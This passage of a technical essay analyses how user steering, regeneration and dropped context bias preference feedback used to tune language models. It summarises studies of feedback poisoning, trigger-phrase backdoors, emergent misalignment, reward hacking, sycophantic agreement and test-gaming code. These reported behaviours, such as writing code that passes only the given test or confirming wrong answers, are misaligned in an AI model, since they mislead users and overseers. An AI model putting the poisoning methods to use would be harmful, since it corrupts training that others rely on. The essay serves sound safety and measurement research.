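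B would lose to A even if the steered users' tastes counted as much as everyone else's. If all 1,100 users saw A, 700 would approve, or 64%. If all of them saw B, 400 ordinary users and 100 steered ones would approve, or 45%. Steered users account for 9% of conversations, but they supply 71% of B's ratings and 5% of A's.

The size of the distortion follows a simple formula. Write m(y,s) for the approval rate of y among users in context s, and b̄(y) for the share of all logged answers that are y. For a learner that pools contexts,

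bias(y) = Cov[b(y|x,s), m(y,s)] / b̄(y),

where the covariance runs over the contexts in the log. It is positive when the contexts that produce an answer most often are also the ones where users like it most, which is what one expects if people ask for what they like. In the example the covariance is about 0.024 for B and 0.028 for A. But B makes up only 6% of the answers and A 94%, so the bias is 37 percentage points for B and 3 for A. Steering therefore distorts the ratings of rare answers most. These are also the answers for which the log contains the fewest ordinary ratings to set against the steered ones.

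A larger log would not help, because with a thousand times as many conversations of both kinds, the pooled rates would still be 83% and 67%, with smaller margins of error. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automatic judges that favour long answers, where judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. It also describes a similar reversal in systems that route each query to one of several models. If the system sends harder queries to the larger model, that model's logged results can look worse than the smaller model's even if it would do better on every query.

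### Regeneration leaves no trace in the context

A carefully designed learning method can account for steering text because the text appears in the context. Regeneration is harder to account for because it changes which answers get rated without changing the prompt.

Suppose a user wants B, asks the plain question and keeps regenerating until B appears. Each draw has a 0.02 chance of producing B, so the user needs 1/0.02 = 50 draws on average. The user then gives B a thumbs-up. A log that keeps only rated answers gains one row, containing the plain question, answer B and the thumbs-up, and omits the 49 or so earlier answers.

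If 21 people who do this replace the 100 steered users in the earlier example, B's approval rate on the plain question becomes 29/41, or 71%, and overtakes A's 70%. The true rates in this group of 1,021 people are 69% for A and 41% for B. Even a learner that separates contexts perfectly would get the order wrong, because all these rows have the same context. About 2% of the users have reversed the order, using roughly 1,050 draws, all but 21 of which never reach the log.

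An answer with probability 0.2 takes five draws on average to appear, and many users might go that far for a birthday message or a picture, though few people will ask for 50 versions. The user's motive doesn't affect the calculation, because someone who simply likes B and someone who wants to push the model towards B produce the same row of data.

### How sampling changes the result of comparisons

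With pairwise comparisons, steering can change the learned ranking even if every user still rates every answer sincerely and in the same way as before. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that when users differ in taste, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a random user prefers an answer to another drawn from the same data. An answer's Borda count therefore depends on which other answers are in the data, and steering can change those.

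In their example, half of the users give answers y₁, y₂ and y₃ hidden scores of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. y₂ has the highest average score, 5, against 4.5 for y₁ and 4 for y₃. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y₂ beats y₁ in 50.2% of comparisons. But y₁ beats y₃ about 57% of the time, and y₂ beats y₃ only about 52% of the time, because a user's vote counts once however strong the preference behind it. Comparisons with y₃ therefore help y₁ more than y₂. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common and y₃'s share of the answers rises from 2% to 4%, DPO goes from ranking y₂ above y₁ to ranking it below, even with unlimited data. Users who steered the model towards y₃ could thus change how it ranks y₁ and y₂.

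The example is sensitive to small changes in sampling because y₁ and y₂ are almost tied in direct comparisons. Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in survey data with a larger change in sampling. They used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated scores for each political group. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the four possible answers changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

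Sampling matters even when users agree. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which all the comparisons follow one set of scores, but the model is too simple to represent them. Three answers have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The model has a single adjustable number, and changing it to make the first answer more probable makes the second less probable. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gave the best answer the highest probability, 48%. With 50 comparisons between the other two answers and five for each pair that included the best one, DPO gave the best answer the lowest probability, 21%. The first answer's many wins over the third had pushed the number up, which lowered the best answer's probability. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so it can separate answers far better, but answers still share those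 numbers, so it still matters which pairs users bring into the log.

### Experiments on reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how weak overlap affects a reward model by varying how strongly two traits of the answers were correlated in training data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model answers. If technical answers nearly always cite sources, for example, you can't tell from the ratings whether users liked the technical language or the sources. As the correlation rose, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 64.5% to 57.8% (chance is 50%) on data where the two traits were correlated differently than in training.

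On data like the training set, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out rows of the same log would see little sign of a problem. The experiment used synthetic preferences, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly such traits are correlated in a real product.

Athey and colleagues explain why the error can go unnoticed. A user reacts to an answer as a whole, so the measured effect of one trait includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. This measurement is right for a developer whose models will keep producing the trait in that combination, but misleading if a new model produces the trait on its own.

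In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examine confounding directly. They use the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF, give each rater one of those two aims, and vary the probability ρ that the aim matches the prompt type. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type gives no information about the rater's aim. At ρ = 1, everyone who writes a prompt of one type also judges the answers by that standard, as when the people who write provocative prompts are always the ones who want a harmful answer.

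They compared three designs of reward model:

- The Base model receives the rater's aim as an additional input, next to the prompt and the answer.
- The Multihead model first builds a shared representation of the prompt and answer without using the aim. It then has a separate output for each aim.
- The Adversarial model adds a training objective that discourages the representation from carrying information about the aim, so that the model cannot use the prompt type as a stand-in for it.

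The hardest test is on mismatched cases, in which a rater with one aim judges answers to a prompt of the other type. Accuracy there was:

| Match between aim and prompt type (ρ) | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The Adversarial design did best of the three when the training data contained some mismatched cases, beating the Base model by 3 to 4 percentage points. At ρ = 1 there were no mismatched cases, and all three designs fell below 55%, with the more elaborate designs slightly worse than the simple one. Variation in the data mattered more than the choice of design. Moving from ρ = 1 to ρ = 0.5 improved the Base model by 5 points and the Adversarial model by 10.

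In all three designs, the researchers knew each rater's aim, which a feedback log doesn't record, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user was pleased to get a safe answer or pleased to have got round the safety rules. The developer could try to guess the aim from the prompt, but if the guess depends only on the prompt type, the guessed aim and the prompt type will always match, which recreates the case of ρ = 1.

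## Can feedback on steered answers change the answers everyone gets?

Preference tuning on a steered conversation makes the answer the user liked more likely in that context. Most people will never type the steering text, so the rating affects them only if its effect carries over to the same question asked without that text. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the effect carried over completely because the learner ignored the steering text. A real language model receives that text as input, and experiments have found that the effect can carry over almost completely, hardly at all, or anywhere in between.

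### Why ratings can carry over, and why they may not

A language model uses the same weights in every context. Suppose a training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that makes answer y more likely under the steering text. On the plain question, the answer's log-probability then changes by approximately

η · ⟨∇log π_θ(y|x), ∇log π_θ(y|x,s)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. It is probably positive in most cases, because a steered prompt usually contains the plain question word for word and the answer is the same in both gradients. So a thumbs-up for a goldfish poem whose sentences all start with g should make such poems at least slightly more likely for people who just ask for a goldfish poem.

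The effect may be tiny, though, if the steering text already accounts for the answer. A model that follows instructions well will start nearly every sentence with g when a user asks for that, so training can only slightly raise the probability of such answers. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of y against one other answer, the slope of log π_θ(y|x,s) with respect to that parameter is 1 − π_θ(y|x,s). The slope is 0.5 when y has probability 0.5, but only 0.02 when y has probability 0.98.

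Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, combine the two considerations in one formula. Let T measure how strongly a model shows some trait, such as flattery. Before training, its level under the steering text is T_s, and training moves it to T*. The change on plain questions is then

k · (T* − T_s),

where k is the fraction of the change under the steering text that also appears without it. Suppose a model flatters the user in 5% of answers to plain questions and in 60% when the user asks for compliments, and that training raises the second figure to 90%. With k = 1, flattery on plain questions rises by 30 points, to 35%. With k = 0.1 it rises by 3 points. If the training prompts had contained no request for compliments, and training had still reached 90%, the rise would have been 85 points.

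In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues measured k for eight traits under four combinations of training data and instruction. It was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower where the changes were large. But the steering text was a short request, such as one for a playful response, and k could be much lower with a longer or stranger context.

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Ratings work differently because the logged answers come from the model itself. If every answer received the same rating, a policy gradient of the kind Cursor uses would on average leave the model unchanged, since

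average of ∇log π_θ(y|x,s), with y drawn from π_θ(y|x,s), = 0.

Probabilities add up to one, so raising some must lower others. The model changes only because users rate some of the sampled answers higher than others. Steering text may therefore explain why an answer appeared without explaining why the user preferred it. If the steering text makes two answers about equally likely and the user always rewards the same one, the model can still learn that preference, and it may also learn it for the question without steering text.

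### An experiment with a user in bad faith

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with a hypothetical user who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. The user writes a prompt that makes an unwanted answer about as likely as a normal one, then rates the unwanted answer up and the normal one down. The developer tunes the model on these ratings together with everyone else's. The researchers then asked the model the question without the steering text.

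Most of the experiments used KTO and Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. The standard training set had 2,000 examples. Of these, 10% were poisoned, meaning that someone had planted them to change the model, and the rest came from a version of UltraFeedback. In some tests, the model chose between a true and a false statement. In others, it answered an open-ended question, and GPT-4o judged the answer.

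| What the user rewarded | Poisoned examples | Test | Unwanted answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 51% or 65%, depending on the context (5% before) |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 81% (34% before) |
| False financial news | 100, with 10,000 clean | Two options | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 53% |
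| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented animals and false news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open-ended | Little change |
| Invented animals | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

Random picking would give 50% on the two-option questions, so a rise from 5% to 51% shows that the model lost its preference for the true statement, but not that it came to prefer the false one. The figures of 65% and above do show a preference for the false statement. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so tuning hadn't simply ruined the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. But the paper's appendix shows that the training and test sets drew false statements from a shared file, so the model may partly have been picking sentences it had learned to produce.

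On open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use, the outcome depended on the content. Insecure code appeared in 60% of solutions after 200 poisoned examples, while false claims about invented animals hardly appeared until half of a much larger training set was poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between habits it already has than to make it assert something new. This agrees with the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which an answer that the reference model almost never gives needs a very high score to become common.

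For comparison, the researchers also put the false claims into the training set as answers to the plain question, which would require direct access to the developer's data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of two-option tests and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. KTO can therefore teach such claims, but they mostly failed to carry over from the steered context to an open-ended plain question. Some of the gap between the two kinds of test may come from the training settings, because the open-ended runs used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to stop the model from collapsing.

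Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animals experiment with DPO and call the effects comparable to KTO's. They report 11% on two-option tests and 5% on open-ended ones. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the untuned model, but either way it is far below 51% or 65%. This suggests that the choice of method matters a good deal, at least with these settings.

The researchers also tried such a context on GPT-5, a commercial model, and it gave the unwanted answer about 43% of the time. However, they tuned only open models and never trained a separate reward model, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. In a pipeline like the one for Meta's chatbot, the reward model scores answers that the chatbot has just written. If the chatbot never makes a false claim in reply to the plain question, the reward model never gets one to score, whatever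 it learned from the log. This safeguard would be weaker against insecure code, since models sometimes write it unprompted.

A user acting in good faith can produce the same kind of data. For example, someone might ask the model to surprise them with either a serious or a silly answer, then heart the silly ones. The request makes both kinds of answer likely, and the feedback rewards one of them. Real logs also contain less innocent examples, such as a conversation Liu and colleagues reproduce in which a user gave positive feedback on a jailbroken answer.

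### Does a larger log dilute the effect?

In the tests with false news, Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. A single user's ratings might therefore affect a large product's model, even though they are a tiny share of the total.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale in a different kind of training. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but not when there were 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.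 They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

These results support the claim about numbers, but they don't show that feedback carries over to plain questions. The imagined attacker could write whole training examples, and the models learned by imitation. The fine-tuned models also still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar phrase. One likely reason is that the training set contained as many harmful requests refused without the trigger as answered with it, so the models could learn to tell the two contexts apart.

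The clean examples in *LLM Hypnosis* offered no such contrast, because they came from a general dataset that presumably didn't mention the invented animals. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean feedback is "largely orthogonal" to the poisoned examples and so fails to cancel them. The inner product above is close to zero for unrelated questions, so training on one has almost no effect on the other.

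If that is right, the total size of the log offers little protection, but a large number of ordinary ratings for the targeted question and similar ones should help. A request for a birthday message would have plenty of these ratings, while a question about an obscure software library might have none. This is still a conjecture, because neither group varied the number of ordinary ratings on the targeted question while holding the poisoned examples fixed.

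### Training with a prompt that asks for the trait

In October 2025, Wichers and colleagues and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently published a technique that uses steering text to keep a lesson from spreading to answers given without that text. Both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The technique is for training answers that show both a trait the developer wants and one they don't. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, trains the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out when the model goes into use.

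Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then wrote in Spanish and in capitals on other subjects. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never wrote in Spanish once the instruction was removed, though it still often used capitals.

Another of their experiments is more like a feedback log, in which some users ask for a trait and others don't. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the training examples included no instructions, the model later answered general prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

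The instruction protects only against the behaviour it describes. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment, where the model misbehaves in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous advice or praising Nazis. Training on prompts that included an instruction to be a malicious assistant prevented almost all of this broader misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

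Wichers and colleagues also found that the effect was specific to the instruction when they trained a model on conversations in which the assistant praised users and confirmed their answers to maths problems. Telling the model during training to praise the user reduced later praise, but not agreement with wrong answers. Instructions that treated the user's answer as correct reduced that agreement, but not reliably. One that began "Behave as if" worked much better than an almost identical one that began "Respond as if".

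Real users seldom specify every feature of the answer they end up liking. Someone who asks for a cheerful birthday message may get one that is cheerful and also rather long, and rate it highly. The request explains the cheerfulness but not the length, so the rating will probably affect the length of other people's messages more than the tone.

The formula with k predicts that an instruction suppresses a trait better if it draws out more of the trait before training, because the model then has less left to learn. Wichers and colleagues compared many instructions in four settings and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction drew out the trait before training and how well it suppressed the trait. The method failed to suppress toxicity when the instruction was worded as a request to trigger a moderation system. Early results also suggested that the protection weakens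 with longer training.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested a later version on three newer models, with 5,000 training examples and three runs each. These are their results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Trait | Ordinary training, no request | Inoculated, no request | Inoculated, user types the request | Untuned model, user types the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that works only for the given test | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
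| Confirming a user's wrong answer | 29.8% | 17.7% | 50.3% | 51% |
| Harassment score (0–100) | 24.7 | 18.2 | 25.4 | 59 |

The reduction is large for code and modest for the other two traits. In OLMo, another of the models, agreement with wrong answers was unchanged after inoculation, and harassment was more common than after ordinary training. This version of the method also adds clean training examples, so the improvements are not due to the instruction alone.

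The results so far concern imitation, but there is some evidence from reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production training. The misalignment came from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how the training is scored. The rewards in that work came from automatic checks, not users' ratings.

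Part of the effect may come from using a fixed prompt during training, whatever the prompt says. Riché and colleagues point to earlier work arguing that any such prompt can become tied to a trait, so the trait weakens when the prompt is removed. One of the original papers has some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Tan and colleagues tried an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but left out the insecure code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. In a feedback log, each user steers in their own words, so a fixed prompt is presumably less of an issue.

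### What tests on plain questions can miss

In the table above, the inoculated model wrote code that worked only for the given test 4.9% of the time when nobody asked for it, and 75.6% of the time when a user did. The untuned model did so 31.5% of the time when asked. Training made the behavior more common on request and nearly eliminated it otherwise.

A prompt can bring out misaligned answers without explicitly asking for them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. With no system prompt, under 0.4% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The share was 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to put its answer into a code template, although the template asked for nothing harmful.

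Further training can reduce the problem. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the code template fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the template.

Inoculated models can also have surprising triggers. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona under an instruction to take on an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with the instruction and rarely or never did without it. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different instruction produced far fewer accidental triggers. Riché and colleagues similarly found that, in other models, a trait returned under prompts that negated the training instruction, copied its sentence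 structure or shared a few of its keywords.

Another of these experiments resembles a feedback log more closely, because the model learned from its own answers. GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly when instructed to. The researchers then asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction. About 12% of the answers were misaligned when GPT-4.1 had written the training data itself, and about 22% when another model had written it. When the instructions only resembled the original, training on GPT-4.1's own answers removed the misalignment entirely. Training a model on its own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

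A developer who checks only plain questions could therefore conclude that feedback on steered answers had done no harm, even though people whose prompts resembled the steering text were getting different answers. Most of these experiments used training data chosen to be harmful, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary ratings have this effect. With ordinary ratings, the hidden change might be harmless, such as a tendency to rhyme when a prompt mentions a certain topic.

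### When a pipeline drops the steering text

So far we have assumed that the training example contains the steering text, but a pipeline can drop it. Meta's rows contained at most ten earlier turns, so any steering before those turns was missing. Other pipelines might omit the system prompt or the facts a chatbot remembers about a user from past conversations.

A user might invent a kingdom at the start of a long role-play and ask for its capital fifteen turns later. The model makes up a name, and the user gives it a heart. If the training data includes the whole conversation, the heart rewards a good contribution to a story. If the opening is missing, it may reward a made-up answer to a factual question. Similarly, a company could use a system prompt to make a children's app talk like a pirate. If its customers like the app and the pipeline drops the system prompt, their thumbs-ups train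 the model to talk like a pirate to everyone.

Dropping the request removes the protection of inoculation. In the flattery example, the model then has to move 85 points, from 5% to 90%, on what looks like a plain question. With the request in place, it only has to move 30 points, from 60% to 90%, and k determines how much of that change carries over to plain questions.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, a model trained on false claims as answers to the plain question repeated them in 93% of open-ended tests. When the training examples contained the steering text, open-ended answers barely changed. A pipeline that removes the steering text turns the second kind of data into the first, which gives an ordinary user much of the influence that would otherwise require access to the training set. This applies only to steering text that the pipeline removes. The comparison comes from one small model, though the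 direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

A 2025 case study by Azarbal and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues cite, also provides some evidence. Removing explanatory context from the training data led to more reward hacking. This is closer to a direct test, although it didn't involve ratings from users.

Azarbal and colleagues also proposed changing the context deliberately, which they call recontextualization. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under prompts that permit it. The answers contain less misbehaviour than the training prompt would normally produce, so T* is below T_s and the formula predicts less misbehaviour on plain questions too. A pipeline that drops a user's request for a trait does the opposite, because the model trains on an answer that shows more of the trait than the remaining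 prompt would normally produce.

Regenerated answers have no steering text to keep, so the whole effect of their ratings falls on the plain question.

Dropping steering text can also be useful. Jin and colleagues, for example, deliberately left users' complaints out of the training context. When a user says an answer contains a mistake, nearly everyone would want the corrected version from the start, but hardly anyone else would want the version written for a user who asked for every sentence to begin with g. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, so a pipeline that decides what to drop needs another way to tell them apart.

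## Can inverse propensity weighting correct for it?

Inverse propensity weighting corrects an average by weighting each logged answer in inverse proportion to how likely the model was to produce it. If steering made an answer 25 times as likely, the answer counts one twenty-fifth as much. In the example with answers A and B, this puts A back ahead of B. But it doesn't recover ordinary users' approval rates, because it reweights the ratings without changing them.

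The method comes from survey sampling. Suppose a survey reaches one in ten villagers and one in a hundred city dwellers. Each villager stands for 10 people and each city dweller for 100, so weighting their answers by those numbers gives an average that represents the whole population. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, credit the idea to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. Chatbot Arena corrects for the odds of drawing each pair of models in the same way.

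### Why the estimate is unbiased

In a feedback log, the developer wants to know how users would rate answers from the target policy π, but the answers came from the logging policy b. Each row therefore gets the importance weight

w = π(y|x) / b(y|x,s),

and the estimate of V(π) is the average of w · f over the n rows:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ w_i f_i.

To check that this works, take the rows with one particular question x and steering text s. As before, m(y,s) is the approval rate of answer y among users in that context. The model produced y with probability b(y|x,s), so the expected value of w · f is

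Σ_y b(y|x,s) · [π(y|x) / b(y|x,s)] · m(y,s) = Σ_y π(y|x) · m(y,s).

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the approval that π's answers would get from these users. Averaging over the contexts in the log gives the expected value of V̂.

The proof requires the developer to know b(y|x,s). It also requires overlap, because an answer that π might give but b never gives is missing from the sum. Finally, it requires that there be no unmeasured confounding. Otherwise, the users who saw y would not be typical of everyone in their context, and their ratings would not average m(y,s). The term "off-policy" can obscure these conditions. It means only that a different policy produced the data, and a causal reading needs further assumptions (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

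Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used the estimator in a method for learning from the kind of logs that search engines and ad-placement systems keep, and tested it on classification tasks in which an item can have several labels. The system stores the probability of each output next to the feedback, so every row has its own denominator. When a developer uses V̂ to choose between many candidate models, the highest estimate may be high by chance, because V̂ is precise for models that resemble the logging policy and noisy for those that don't. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the estimate's standard error before comparing candidates. Even with this penalty, if the logging policy never gives some of the possible answers, learning can stay suboptimal however large the log becomes.

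### Logs without random choices

Some systems do learn from logs that violate overlap. Commercial translation services usually show only the most probable translation, so b is 1 for that translation and 0 for all others. The weight reduces to π(y|x), which corrects nothing. A model can maximise the estimate by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, whether it was good or bad.

In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) avoided this by dividing by the sum of the weights and by adding predicted scores for translations that weren't in the log. They simulated the feedback by comparing each translation with a reference. Their best method raised the quality of translated TED talks by 2.0 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. The best gain was 2.1 points when the logged translations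 were randomly sampled, so randomness made little difference. They suggest that the variety of input sentences had a similar effect to random sampling, since the same word occurs in many sentences and gets different translations.

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) repeated the exercise with people. Nine users judged about 1,000 database queries that a program had written in response to questions about maps. Training on their judgements raised the program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57.5 to 58.4. With 22,765 simulated judgements, the score reached 64.4.

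Developers can therefore improve a model from feedback without knowing any propensities. But the people who judged the queries hadn't written the questions, so they couldn't steer the program. In a chat log, much of the variety in the inputs comes from users who steer. Prompts that bring out answer B come mostly from people who like B, so this variety can't safely replace random choices.

### Does steering text count as context?

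The input in Swaminathan and Joachims's formula is whatever the system received. A developer who applies the formula to a chatbot has to decide whether the input includes the steering text, and the result depends on this decision.

If steering text counts as part of the context, the target policy receives it too, and the weight is π(y|x,s)/b(y|x,s). In a fresh log from the current model, the numerator and denominator are equal, so every row has weight 1 and weighting changes nothing. The estimate correctly measures how well the model serves people who write these prompts, which is what Cursor wants to know about its Tab model. It doesn't measure how people would rate answers to the same question without the steering text.

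If steering text counts as part of the sampling mechanism, the weight is π(y|x)/b(y|x,s). The developer can get the numerator by computing the model's probability of the logged answer given the plain question, without generating a new answer.

In the A/B example, steering changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.5 each. Ordinary rows keep a weight of 1. A steered A has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, and a steered B has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

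| Rows | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 980 | 1 | 980 | 686 |
| A, steered | 50 | 1.96 | 98 | 0 |
| B, ordinary | 20 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| B, steered | 50 | 0.04 | 2 | 2 |

B's estimated approval is now 10/22 = 0.45 and A's is 686/1078 = 0.64. This restores the correct order, which the pooled rates of 0.83 for B and 0.67 for A had reversed. The estimates still differ from the true rates among ordinary users, which are 0.40 for B and 0.70 for A.

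After weighting, B's rate is 45% and A's is 64%, as they would be if all 1,100 users saw both, each user in their own context. The steered users no longer supply most of B's ratings, but their 100 opinions still count, and all of them favour B and oppose A.

The denominator must account for the steering text. A developer who doesn't have the recorded probabilities might estimate them from how often each answer appears in the whole log. B makes up 6.4% of the answers, so every B row would get the weight 0.02/0.064 = 0.31. Multiplying all of B's rows by the same number leaves their average at 0.83.

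### When the rating depends on the request

Whether 0.45 and 0.64 are good estimates depends on why the steered users rated as they did, which can't be determined from the log. If they like B and dislike A whatever they type, these are the true rates for the whole group of 1,100. But they may have asked for B as a joke and rated whether the model went along with it. In that case, they might have rated like everyone else if they had asked the plain question, and the true rates would then be 0.40 and 0.70.

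To use the estimate for the plain question, a developer must assume that m(y,s) doesn't depend on s. This assumption fails whenever users ask for a style and rate how well the answer follows it, as with the goldfish poem whose sentences all start with g.

Weighting also magnifies complaints about ignored instructions. When the model ignores a request for B and gives A, the user presses thumbs-down. A is a likely answer to the plain question, so the thumbs-down gets extra weight. In the example, 50 such complaints count as 98, and they alone lower A's estimate from 0.70 to 0.64. They can even make the estimate of the model's overall value less accurate. Ordinary users' true average for the unsteered model is 0.69, while the average rating in the log is 0.68 without weighting and 0.63 with it.

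Discarding the steered conversations would give 0.40 and 0.70 on average, and it would lose surprisingly little information. A standard measure of how much data remains after weighting is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to control how strongly a training step relies on old data. B's 70 ratings have an effective sample size of 22²/20.08, or about 24, and 20 of the 70 are ordinary ratings that the developer would have kept anyway. The main reason to keep the other 50 is that the tastes of the people who gave them should count.

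Both approaches require separating the question from the steering text, which isn't always possible. If a user asks for a birthday message that sounds like a pirate, the developer can treat "sounds like a pirate" as the steering text. But if the tenth message in a conversation is "make it shorter", there is no plain question from which to compute π(y|x). Weighting also doesn't change which questions are in the log, so if the people who steer ask unusual questions, those questions keep their share of the average.

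The recorded probabilities can't correct for regeneration. In the earlier example, 21 people ask the plain question and redraw until they get B. The log records B's probability as 0.02, which is correct for a single draw, so the weight is 0.02/0.02 = 1 and B's approval rate stays at 71%. But these users were almost certain to end up rating B, so the denominator should be close to 1 and the weight close to 0.02. With that weight, B's approval rate becomes 8.42/20.42, or 41%, which is the true rate among all 1,021 people. To calculate the correct weight, the developer would need to know when each user would have stopped redrawing.

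### Why long answers get extreme weights

A and B each had a single probability, but the probability of a real answer is a product over its tokens. Its weight is therefore also a product:

w = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T, where r_t is the token's probability without the steering text divided by its probability with it, given the tokens before it.

Suppose the model chooses between two possible tokens at each position. With the steering text it gives each of them 50%, and without it 55% and 45%. Each ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9, which looks harmless. For ratios that are independent of one another, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of the whole weight as

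Var(w) = (1 + χ₁²)(1 + χ₂²) … (1 + χ_T²) − 1,

where χ_t² is the variance of the ratio at token t, here 0.01. The variance grows exponentially with the length of the answer:

| Tokens in the answer | Variance of the weight | Typical (median) weight | Effective size of a log with 100,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 37,000 |
| 500 | 144 | 0.08 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.007 | 5 |

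The average weight is 1 at every answer length, but in long answers nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few very large ones raise the average to 1.

Steering often changes some tokens far more than this. Suppose 3% of sentences in an ordinary goldfish poem start with g, and 97% do when the user asks for it. If all ten sentences of a poem start with g, the opening words alone multiply its weight by (0.03/0.97)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A thumbs-up for that poem has practically no effect, which is reasonable because people who ask the plain question would almost never see such a poem. But a poem that ignored the instruction in all ten sentences would have a weight of about 10¹⁵. The proof that the estimate is unbiased relies on rows like that one, which are too rare to appear in any real log.

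Inverse propensity weighting can be inaccurate even for single sentences. Lawrence and colleagues applied it to 10,000 randomly sampled translations to estimate the quality of a better translation system. Their estimate was 4.0 BLEU points too high for TED talks and 7.8 points too low for news, although that system was only about 3 points better than the one that produced the samples. Repeated runs varied by less than a point, so most of the error was systematic. The estimates were self-normalised, which is a common way to reduce variance but adds some bias.

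### What clipping and self-normalising cost

The simplest way to limit the variance is to clip the weights, replacing w with the smaller of w and a cap M. A low cap makes the estimate more stable but more biased, because it reduces the weight of the answers that the target policy favours most compared with the logging policy. In the A/B example, a cap of 1 leaves B at 0.45 and returns A to its pooled rate of 0.67. A's estimate is now closer to 0.70, but only because the clipped rows happen to be complaints about ignored requests.

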